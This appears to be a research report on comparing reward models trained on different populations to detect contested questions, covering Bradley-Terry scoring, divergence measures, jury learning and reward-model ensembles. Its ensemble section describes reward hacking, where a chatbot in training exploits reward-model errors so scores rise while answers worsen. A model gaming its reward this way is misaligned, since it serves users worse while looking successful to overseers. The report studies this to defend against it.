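# Disagreement between group reward models as a signal of contested questions

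## Reward models, populations and contested questions

People ask chatbots questions such as "Should the city expand car-free streets?" One resident wants quieter streets and cleaner air, while another cannot walk far and depends on a car that stops at the door. They may know the same facts about traffic and still want different answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses this question as an example and lists three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access.

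A chatbot's answers depend partly on a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers numerically. Developers train the reward model on human raters' judgements so that its scores follow what the raters preferred, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. They usually pool all the raters' judgements, but they could instead train several group reward models, each on the ratings of one population, such as drivers or people without a car. These models should give the highest score to the same answer about the boiling point of water, but they may diverge, or disagree about which answer is better, when the question is about car-free streets. That divergence might show which questions need different treatment, such as an answer that sets out several positions or a decision left to someone else. Whether it does depends largely on what a reward model learns from its raters and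 why raters disagree.

### From raters' choices to a trained chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

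In the second step, a rater reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice together form a preference pair. To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small output layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

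P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 0.5. A one-point lead for A raises it to about 0.73, and a two-point lead to about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. As Lambert points out, adding ten points to every score would leave each probability unchanged, so a single score means nothing by itself. Separately trained reward models also don't share a zero point, so comparisons between them have to use gaps or rankings.

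Training penalises the reward model for wrong predictions. The penalty for each preference pair is −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Developers adjust the model to make the average penalty over all pairs as low as they can.

RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after its first pass over large amounts of text. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on preference pairs. But no program can check an answer about car-free streets, so human preferences remain an important source of guidance on such questions.

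### What one pooled model hides

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and depart from it only by chance, more often when two answers are close. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) expresses this as a single reward function behind every choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this implies preferences are never circular, one number captures everything a rater cares about, and it makes no difference who the rater is. Both works add that real preferences often violate these conditions.

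Suppose that half the raters prefer answer A, which recommends a broad expansion of car-free streets, and half prefer answer B, which recommends keeping current access. The average penalty is lowest when the formula reproduces the raters' actual split, which here requires equal scores. The reward model would also learn equal scores if no rater cared and each chose by tossing a coin.

Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example of the more troubling case, in which two groups are equal in size and option A is chosen by 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Applying their figures to reward models gives the following gaps.

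| Raters whose choices train the model | Share preferring A | Score gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| First group only | 80% | +1.39 |
| Second group only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both groups pooled | 50% | 0 |

A single reward model trained on pooled preferences gives the same result whether the population is indifferent or firmly divided, and only separate models for each group show the division.

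A pooled reward model can also hide disagreement when raters split unevenly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of customers prefer an answer that omits the grant and the other 20% want the information, the pooled model scores the answer without it 1.39 points higher. The gap would be the same if every customer mildly preferred to leave the grant out. A chatbot trained with this model would mention the grant less often, which would help most users slightly but greatly harm the students who need it. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input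 to the reward model, such as the customer's income in this example.

In practice, pooled models do not reliably give two answers similar scores even when raters are split between them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Developers commonly reduce such ratings to a majority vote before training, so a narrow majority and a unanimous choice produce the same label. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and also on every individual rating. With both methods, the difference between the two answers' scores was similar whether raters had disagreed or agreed. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to strongly favor one answer even where raters were divided.

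Collecting more pairwise choices would not solve the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater in a mixed pool, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Group reward models get the missing information another way, from records of which population each rater belongs to.

### Five causes of disagreement

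Raters can disagree for reasons unrelated to a deep division in society. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters themselves. Separating them into five causes is more useful for deciding how a chatbot should respond.

In a conflict of values, people agree on the facts but weigh them differently. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) includes a clear example from an earlier dataset. A virus that causes paraplegia threatens four patients. One patient's bone marrow could save them, but the procedure would leave that patient paraplegic. The question is whether it should go ahead. The prompt specifies every relevant fact, so any disagreement comes mainly from what people think is right.

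Disputes about facts are different, because better evidence could in principle settle them. A shopkeeper and a transport planner who both want a shop to survive may disagree about whether car-free streets reduce its takings, and their disagreement is easily mistaken for a clash of values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of three debates about the risks of AI, found that the speakers differed mostly over what would happen and how the world works. Differences over which outcomes were desirable were not the largest source of conflict in any of the debates. This result may not carry over to the general public, because the speakers were experts or close to it. The analysis may also have missed some differences in values, which people often leave unspoken, though its method did try to recover unstated premises. The result is still a reason for caution before calling a heated argument a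 moral one.

The next three causes, taste, unclear prompts and rater error, all appear in the examples that Zhang and colleagues collected. One user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and raters' tastes differed over two playful verses. Another wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a common database program. This prompt had at least two sensible readings, and one answer described the program in the first person while the other imitated its command line. A third user asked for an algorithm to find a certain object in number theory, and one answer confidently offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who preferred that answer for sounding authoritative would be making an error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of preference data, along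 with time pressure and a liking for longer answers. Xu and Jurgens also cite a study in which the same rater gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time.

A single prompt can involve several causes of disagreement, and researchers do not always agree on which are present. *Diverging Preferences* reports that when three of its authors independently labelled the causes in 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement was just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's scheme also has no separate class for conflicts of values. The closest class is disagreement over whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request, such as one user's request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

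In this report, a question is contested only if informed people disagree on it because of their values, and not because of error, taste or an unclear prompt. One way to apply this definition is to ask whether people would still disagree if they all accepted the same facts. For example, whether to make streets car-free is a contested question if a resident who wants clean air and a resident who needs a car would still disagree.

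Other researchers define contested questions differently. The "no-consensus" questions in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* have several valid answers and are likely to divide raters, so they can include puzzles about what caused an event. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) has a language model first label an issue as one of "consensus" or "pluralism" and then applies different criteria to the answer. The narrower definition makes divergence harder to use as a signal. Random slips should largely cancel out over many ratings, but Xu and Jurgens stress that much variation between raters is systematic, and a reward model can learn systematic variation of any kind. If one population likes long answers and another likes short ones, their reward models will diverge even on an uncontested question, such as one about necklaces.

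### Balanced answers, deferral and three forms of pluralism

One way a chatbot can treat a contested question differently is to give a balanced answer, which sets out the main reasonable positions without choosing one. On car-free streets, it would give the case for a broad expansion, for exemptions and for current access, while still stating well-established facts definitely. An answer that says only that opinions differ is not usefully balanced, because it leaves out the positions themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document of principles for its Claude models, calls for something close to a balanced answer on subjects "where reasonable people disagree". It also calls for several perspectives where empirical consensus is lacking, so it covers disputed facts as well as contested questions, and it warns against deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy.

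Deferral means leaving the judgement to the user, a human reviewer or an authorised body. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes helping people "make up their own minds", which is deferral to the user, and Anthropic likewise refers to users' right to reach their own conclusions. Deferral to a reviewer or an authorised body matters more when an AI system acts as well as talks. If residents disagree about closing a road, an assistant that processes a city's street permits cannot settle the matter by presenting both sides, but it can pass the decision to an official or the council. Deferral is compatible with balance, since one reply can present several views and leave the decision to someone else.

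*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways an AI system can reflect diverse views. The first, Overton pluralism, means presenting all the reasonable answers to a prompt. This set of answers is called a window after the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which someone can conclusively verify or an overwhelming majority across backgrounds would accept, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or the agreement of a significant part of the population. A balanced answer is a more modest version that covers only the main positions. Both risk false balance, because if the window is too wide, a fringe claim appears equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each position has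 may help, though Sorensen and colleagues observe that language models do this poorly.

Under steerable pluralism, the system adapts to a chosen view. For example, if a user asks for an answer on car-free streets that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the system should follow that priority faithfully. Someone still has to decide which views the system may adopt, and a broad label such as "drivers" can reduce the people it describes to a stereotype.

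Distributional pluralism means matching how often each view occurs in a population. If 50% of residents favoured broad expansion, 30% exemptions and 20% current access, the system's answers over many conversations would follow the same proportions. Sorensen and colleagues see its main use as simulating a population, for instance to pilot a survey, and they report early evidence that standard training makes language models worse at this. The match has little value for a resident who asks only once, because that person receives one of the three positions more or less at random, with no sign that other residents receive different ones.

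## The case for comparing reward models trained on different populations

Developers need a way to identify the questions on which a chatbot should give a balanced answer or defer. Asking a panel of people about every prompt would be far too slow. The proposal is to replace the panel with group reward models and treat strong disagreement between them as a sign that a question may be contested.

As of December 2026, no published system appears to run this whole procedure. Researchers have built and tested several of its parts, mostly in content moderation, where people or software decide which online comments break the rules.

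### The procedure

In its strongest form, the proposal has nine steps.

1. Choose the populations, such as drivers and people without a car.
2. Collect ratings from each population. Everyone should compare the same pairs of answers, because otherwise the models might diverge only because their raters saw different prompts.
3. Train one reward model per population, starting from the same language model and using the same settings.
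4. Take a new prompt and generate several candidate answers.
5. Score each candidate with each group reward model.
6. For every pair of candidates, convert each model's two scores into the probability that its population prefers the first, and measure how far these probabilities diverge.
7. Average the divergence over all the pairs.
8. Compare the average with a threshold, which developers set beforehand using prompts that people have already judged to be contested or uncontested.
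9. Route the prompt. Below the threshold, the chatbot answers as usual. Above it, the chatbot gives a balanced answer or defers.

With eight candidates and five populations, the fifth step requires 40 scores, and the sixth requires simple arithmetic on 28 pairs of candidates. Writing eight full answers would probably take more compute than scoring them. A developer without enough compute to do this for every prompt could run the procedure on a sample of past prompts to learn which topics tend to produce divergence.

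Training a separate model for each population also takes longer than training one shared model. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) compared ways of predicting whether each of 18 raters would label posts from the social network Gab as hate speech. Eighteen separate models took about 158 minutes to train on one portion of the data. A single model with shared lower layers and a separate output layer for each rater took about 22 minutes, and it predicted the raters' labels more accurately because the shared layers learned from all the posts. Group reward models could share layers in the same way. However, the separate models tracked disagreement between raters slightly better, so sharing layers might shorten training but weaken the signal.

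### From scores to probabilities

Suppose answer A recommends a broad expansion of car-free streets and answer B recommends keeping current access. The drivers' model scores A at 7 and B at 9, while the model for people without a car scores A at 1 and B at −1. B scores two points higher than A in the drivers' model and two points lower in the other, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the probability of preferring A is 0.12 for a driver and 0.88 for someone without a car. Comparing only the two models' scores for A would wrongly suggest that drivers like it much more than people without a car do.

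Comparing raw scores is misleading because separately trained models do not share a zero point. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, so subtracting its average score over all prompts would not solve the problem. More data would not solve it either, because *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the scores approach the true rewards only up to an additive constant.

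The size of a point is also a convention. A more general version of the formula divides the gap by a number s, which represents how erratically raters choose:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic((r(A) − r(B)) / s)

Doubling every score and the noise scale s gives the same choice probabilities, so the two cannot be estimated separately from raters' choices. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that s equals one, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows. A population with strong preferences and erratic choices can therefore have the same score gap as one with mild preferences and consistent choices.

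A probability avoids both problems because it is a prediction about people's choices. If the drivers' model gives 0.12, about 12 in 100 drivers should choose A, and developers can check this against ratings held out of training. This check matters because an overconfident model that gives 0.99 when the true share is 0.80 could greatly inflate the divergence. Like the pooled scores in the Pell Grant example, probabilities still leave out how much people care.

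### Measuring divergence

The next task is to reduce the models' probabilities to one number. A suitable measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable a choice is:

h(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A choice with a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of one bit, like a coin toss, and a certain choice has an entropy of zero. The divergence is the entropy of the groups' average probability minus the average of their entropies:

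divergence = h(average of the groups' p) − average of the groups' h(p)

The first term measures how hard it is to predict the choice of a person from a randomly chosen group, and the second measures how hard this remains once the group is known. Their difference is how much knowing a person's group helps predict their choice. *DISCO* (2025) proves that, for equally weighted models, this difference equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard statistical measure. For a choice between two answers, the divergence ranges from zero to one bit.

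In a firmer division over car-free streets, people without a car prefer A with probability 0.95 and drivers with probability 0.05. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each group's probability has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so the divergence is about 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If both groups instead have a probability of 0.5, the average is still 0.5, but each group's entropy is 1 bit and the divergence is zero. A pooled model would give 0.5 in both cases.

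| Situation | First group's p | Second group's p | Average p | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly opposed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Opposed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Narrowly opposed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Each evenly split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same preference, different strength | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

In the last row, both groups prefer A, yet the divergence is higher than for two groups that narrowly prefer opposite answers. A developer who cares mainly about opposite preferences could also require that at least two models rank the answers differently. However, a narrow opposition such as 0.60 and 0.40 may be training noise.

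*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used the same formula to choose the most informative examples to label, which are those where the average prediction is uncertain but each plausible version of the model is confident. Those versions are alternative explanations of the same data, whereas the proposal replaces them with models trained on different populations.

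Other formulas would probably give similar results. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) compared models aligned with different communities and found that the Jensen-Shannon divergence correlated above 0.94 with three alternative measures. Reducing each group to its most common answer makes a larger difference. In *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of simulated demographic groups, this made the groups look more sharply separated than when each group's full spread of answers was kept. In the table above, it would raise the divergence between the narrowly opposed groups from 0.03 bits to 1 bit.

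### What separate models add

The most direct benefit is learning who disagrees. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) argues that designers usually need to know who disagrees and why, not only how many people do. For a question about car-free streets, group reward models would show that drivers favour one answer and people without a car the other, so developers would know whose concerns a balanced answer should cover. The scores come without reasons, so someone still has to work out whether the populations differ over values, facts or writing style.

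Separate models can also reveal a minority that pooling hides. Suppose that high-income families make up 80% of the college-admissions chatbot's customers, and that 95% of them prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, compared with 5% of low-income families. Overall, 77% of customers would prefer the omission, so a pooled model would favour it by about 1.2 points. Separate models for the two groups would produce a divergence of 0.71 bits, or 0.49 bits if the formula weighted the groups by size, so the choice of weights affects how visible a minority is.

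Existing reward models seem to favour some groups over others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with the survey answers of different demographic groups and found consistent differences in how closely they matched. The ranking of groups by closeness of match was also fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on one survey dataset. Switching from one pooled model to another would therefore probably not remove this bias.

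The third benefit is speed. Developers collect the ratings once, and the models can then score new prompts without waiting for raters. But their predictions may be weak for small or unusual populations. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 language models on predicting which of about four options a given Reddit community would prefer. The best model was right about 40% of the time, and accuracy fell for smaller communities. These were general models working from a description of each community, so models trained on a community's own ratings might do better. Developers would also have to collect new ratings as opinions change.

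### Splits inside a population

The measure misses a question that divides every population internally. Suppose half the city's residents drive, and drivers are equally common among young and old. A model trained on young residents and one trained on old residents will both give a probability of 0.5 for the broad expansion of car-free streets, so the divergence will be zero. The residents hold the same opinions as in the example that produced 0.71 bits, but the developer has grouped them differently.

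This blind spot comes from the second term of the formula, which subtracts all disagreement inside the groups. The term is there because a group model's output of 0.5, like a pooled model's, may reflect indifference instead of division. Without this subtraction, the measure would catch more contested questions, but also many that nobody cares about.

Splits within groups are probably common. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object to fixed groups partly because raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Lin and Wei's data suggest the same, even though Reddit communities form around shared interests. The average entropy of preferences within a community was 1.54, compared with 2 for an even split among four options. The figure is approximate, because Lin and Wei estimated preferences from comment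 votes and deliberately chose options that differed in popularity and tone. Still, low divergence is weak evidence of agreement, since it shows only that the chosen populations have similar mixtures of opinion.

### Dependence on candidate answers

Group reward models can disagree only about the answers they score. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot produces only secular replies, raters' choices won't show this difference. Faith-affirming replies would then be missing both from the pairs that train the group reward models and from the candidates they score later.

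The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with answers from 21 language models to the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely within every country. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and individual self-expression. When a model generated four answers to a prompt, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one emphasising economic and physical security 30% of the time. Making the models' output more random did not reliably help.

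The two figures rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers simply asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values. The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI model classified the answers, and it had matched the known labels on 80% to 91% of test examples. Still, the improvement is large enough that it makes sense to include such an instruction in the procedure.

Instructions to take sides may work less well on the most sensitive prompts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) assigned three language models to agree with a position, disagree with it or be diplomatic. On sensitive prompts, their answers sometimes drifted towards hedged positions whatever role they had been assigned. Developers would therefore need to check that the candidate answers differ before treating low divergence as a sign that a question is uncontested.

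If the candidate answers are all balanced, the reward models may score them similarly even when the question is contested. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), liberals and conservatives rated AI answers on political issues, and their approval of a balanced answer differed by only 0.01 on average. Missing the contested question does limited harm if the chatbot would have given a balanced answer anyway, but it could matter for an assistant that should have deferred before acting. The failure is more serious when every candidate takes the same side, because the models then score several versions of one recommendation, the divergence stays low, and the user receives a one-sided answer.

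The average divergence over pairs also depends on the mix of candidate answers, even when public opinion is the same. Suppose that two answers support car-free streets and two oppose them, with a divergence of 0.71 bits for each opposing pair and zero for the others. Four of the six pairs are opposing, so the average is 0.48. If only one of eight answers takes the opposing side, seven of the 28 pairs are opposing and the average falls to 0.18. A fixed threshold therefore needs a fairly stable mix of answers. Using the highest divergence instead of the average would reduce this dependence, but one odd pair, such as a long answer and a short one, could then trigger a flag.

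### Jury learning

Jury learning is the best-developed precedent for using models to represent different people's judgements. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 raters. The raters also reported characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. When the researchers reduced the scores to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

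The system combines a language model that reads the comment with a recommender system, the kind of software that predicts which films a viewer will like. It learns a numerical profile for each rater and for the rater's groups, then uses these profiles to predict the rater's score for a new comment. A moderator specifies the characteristics of each juror on a jury, usually of 12. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median verdict and how often the juries differed.

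Gordon and colleagues tested three versions on 5,000 comments the models had not seen. They measured error as the average distance between a model's prediction and the individual rater's score.

| Information available to the model | Average error (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Comment only, with raters pooled | 0.90 |
| Comment and raters' groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, raters' groups and individual raters | 0.61 |

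The pooled model was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full system. This supports the claim that pooling can hide a minority's judgements.

The same results give less support to a procedure that relies on groups alone. Knowing raters' groups reduced the error by 0.09, less than a third of the full system's 0.29 reduction, so most of the predictable variation between raters lay within the recorded groups. Gordon and colleagues modeled individuals partly because treating each group as having one view would hide how much its members differ. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) supports modeling clusters of raters who tend to agree. Such models outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual raters. The choice of populations may therefore matter as much as the decision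 to train separate models.

Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries, and analysed the juries of 16 moderators. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the reversed comments and 37.2% of the time about the rest. Changing whose judgements count therefore had more effect on divisive comments, and the proposal depends on this relationship. However, the difference is moderate, and some decisions may have been reversed because the system was more accurate than the standard classifier, not because of who was on the jury.

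Unlike the proposal, jury learning uses disagreement to reach a verdict on a comment, and it leaves open which comments a platform should send to a jury. The share of juries that reach a different verdict could serve as a flag for contested questions, but Gordon and colleagues did not test it for that use.

### Evidence for the other parts

The closest test of separate models for separate populations comes from Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They recruited a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of raters who belonged to neither group. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments. They then trained one model on each pool's ratings and listed comments on which the models differed most.

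The rater pools disagreed more often about comments that mentioned an identity group. These made up 71% of the comments on which the average ratings of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed. That pattern is promising, but with five ratings per pool, the averages could easily differ by chance. Ratings of comments about identity may also vary more within every pool, which would make chance differences between pools larger.

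Some of the divergence between the trained models looks more like error than a conflict of values. The control pool's model gave a toxicity score of 0.52 to a comment objecting to the idea that gay marriage is a sin, while the LGBTQ pool's model gave it 0.12. The control model also did worse on a separate test of whether a model misclassifies harmless comments containing words such as "gay" as toxic. A developer who treated this divergence as a sign of a contested question might offer a balanced answer where a correction was needed.

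Other researchers have built similar sets of models for online communities. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) trained 100 classifiers, one per community, and ran them all on the same comments. Each predicted whether its community's moderators would remove a comment, and the researchers counted agreement to find norms that most communities share. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, trained models on seven Reddit communities and combined their votes on comments from 30 others, adding explanations for human moderators. Either system could be adapted to measure disagreement, though a decision to remove a comment is much narrower than a preference between two answers.

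There is also evidence that disagreement between models can be informative. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, the spread of predictions across modelled raters tracked real disagreement better than two common estimates of a single model's uncertainty. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve language models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. Scenarios where the models disagreed strongly had 5 to 13 times as many violations of developers' written rules for model behaviour. The models came from different developers and did not represent different populations, so the result supports using disagreement as a warning in general more than it supports group reward models.

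The closest precedent for using the entropy measure with a threshold has the same limitation. To select controversial dilemmas, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asked three AI judges for the probability that each of two actions was right, averaged five responses per judge, and kept 196 dilemmas whose Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeded 0.2. This shows that the calculation is practical, but not that human populations would disagree about the same dilemmas.

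*Venire* (2024) is a working example of the final step, routing. It adds machine-learning guidance to Reddit's moderation queue to help send selected cases to a panel of moderators, so a community doesn't have to review every case jointly. Moderators who tried it made decisions on real cases, and those interviewed beforehand were open to using such a system. A chatbot could similarly pass flagged prompts to reviewers, but most users expect an immediate reply, so a balanced answer is more practical for ordinary conversation.

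The link between population-level disagreement and balanced answers has received less attention. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works available by October 14, 2026 and found none that both met their criteria and tested whether a system covered the range of views within particular countries or demographic subgroups.

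## The case for ensembles trained on the same data

Reward models can disagree even when nobody's values differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) had ten reward models score the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman. All ten had learned from the same preference pairs with the same settings, but their scores varied widely. Differences like these come from chance in training, such as a model's random starting weights and the order of the data.

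An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same data. Developers use ensembles to judge how far they can trust a score, and disagreement within an ensemble is an obvious alternative to group reward models as a warning sign. Developers can measure it without choosing populations or recording who the raters are. Ensembles also matter to anyone who prefers group reward models, because two models trained on different populations will differ partly by chance.

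### Combining scores cautiously

A chatbot in training moves towards answers that score highly, including some that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. If training continues for long enough, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. An answer that exploits one model's mistake gets a high score from that model and ordinary scores from the others, so the disagreement marks a high score that should not be used to train the chatbot.

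Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which trusts the most pessimistic member
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and the developer chooses λ

Suppose five models all give one answer a score of 2, while a second answer gets 6 from one model and much lower scores from the rest.

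| Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6, 2, 2, 1.5, 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The mean favours the second answer because of a single enthusiastic model. The other two rules favour the first.

The minimum and the variance of the models' scores make sense only if the models share a zero point, and separately trained reward models do not. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

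### The 2023 results

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they always knew the "true" score. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its choices. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one the ensemble scored highest. All three rules for combining the models' scores improved the true score of the chosen answer, by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model.

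The researchers then reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree. The improvement rose to about 75%, but the mean now led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. However, reversing labels at random treats all disagreement between raters as error. The large model had one correct preference for every pair, so the experiment contained no contested questions. It is therefore good evidence that ensembles guard against mistakes, but it does not show whether they can identify questions on which people are divided.

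Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But on new answers, two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best.

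Ensembles worked best when their members had separate initial training. When summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their initial training and 85.3% for the average single model.

Even the best ensembles missed errors that all their members made. In the raters' data for a chatbot task, about 8% of answers used a list format, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers did. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. All the members gave these changes higher scores, so the variance penalty did not discourage them.

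### Why extra members may not help

A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a larger ensemble. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of η, then m members carry as much information as

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten members are worth about 1.8 independent models, and a thousand members are still worth slightly less than two.

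*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for chatbots trained on an ensemble's mean score. As the ensemble grows, the members' independent errors average out, and the chatbot's performance approaches what it would be under the average reward that the training process produces. Any bias in that average remains, however many models developers add.

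Using different kinds of model does not fully solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of evaluators from four model families while training a model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Agreement inside an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. Shared errors have a milder effect on the warning signal from group reward models. If every group's model overrates lists, the error largely cancels when developers compare the groups' scores, but an error confined to one group's model creates false divergence.

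### Recent measurements

To save training time, Banerjee and colleagues built their ten-model ensemble by training one full reward model, freezing almost all of it and attaching ten separate output layers. The first model took 51 hours to train, and the ten layers took another seven. Although the members shared nearly all their weights, the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. The gap between a preferred and a rejected answer also varied substantially from member to member, so differences in the members' zero points cannot explain all of the variance.

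They then used the variance in training, penalising a chatbot more for moving away from its starting behaviour where the reward models disagreed. Using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they trained 80 chatbots this way and 80 in the ordinary way. Among the ordinary chatbots, 29% ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance penalty. The two sets did not differ significantly in average quality.

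There is no agreed best way to measure this kind of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods, two of them ensembles, using three training datasets and base models of up to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. The base model's size and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods scored higher for being confident when they matched the preference recorded for each pair. Each pair had only one recorded preference, so the comparison could not test whether a method detects disagreement among raters.

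### Missing knowledge and real variation

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge or data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the data themselves. In preference data, aleatoric uncertainty includes real differences between raters. Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

An ordinary ensemble is limited in what it can reveal about contested questions. Suppose 10,000 residents compare an answer that recommends expanding car-free streets with one that recommends keeping current access, and they split evenly. Every member of a well-trained ensemble should assign each answer a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so the variance between members is close to zero and gives no warning of the split. If only ten residents had rated the pair, the members might disagree sharply even if nearly everyone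 in the city held the same view. Ensemble disagreement can therefore be lowest on the contested questions with the most data. Capturing the residents' split directly requires a different kind of model, such as one that predicts a spread of scores.

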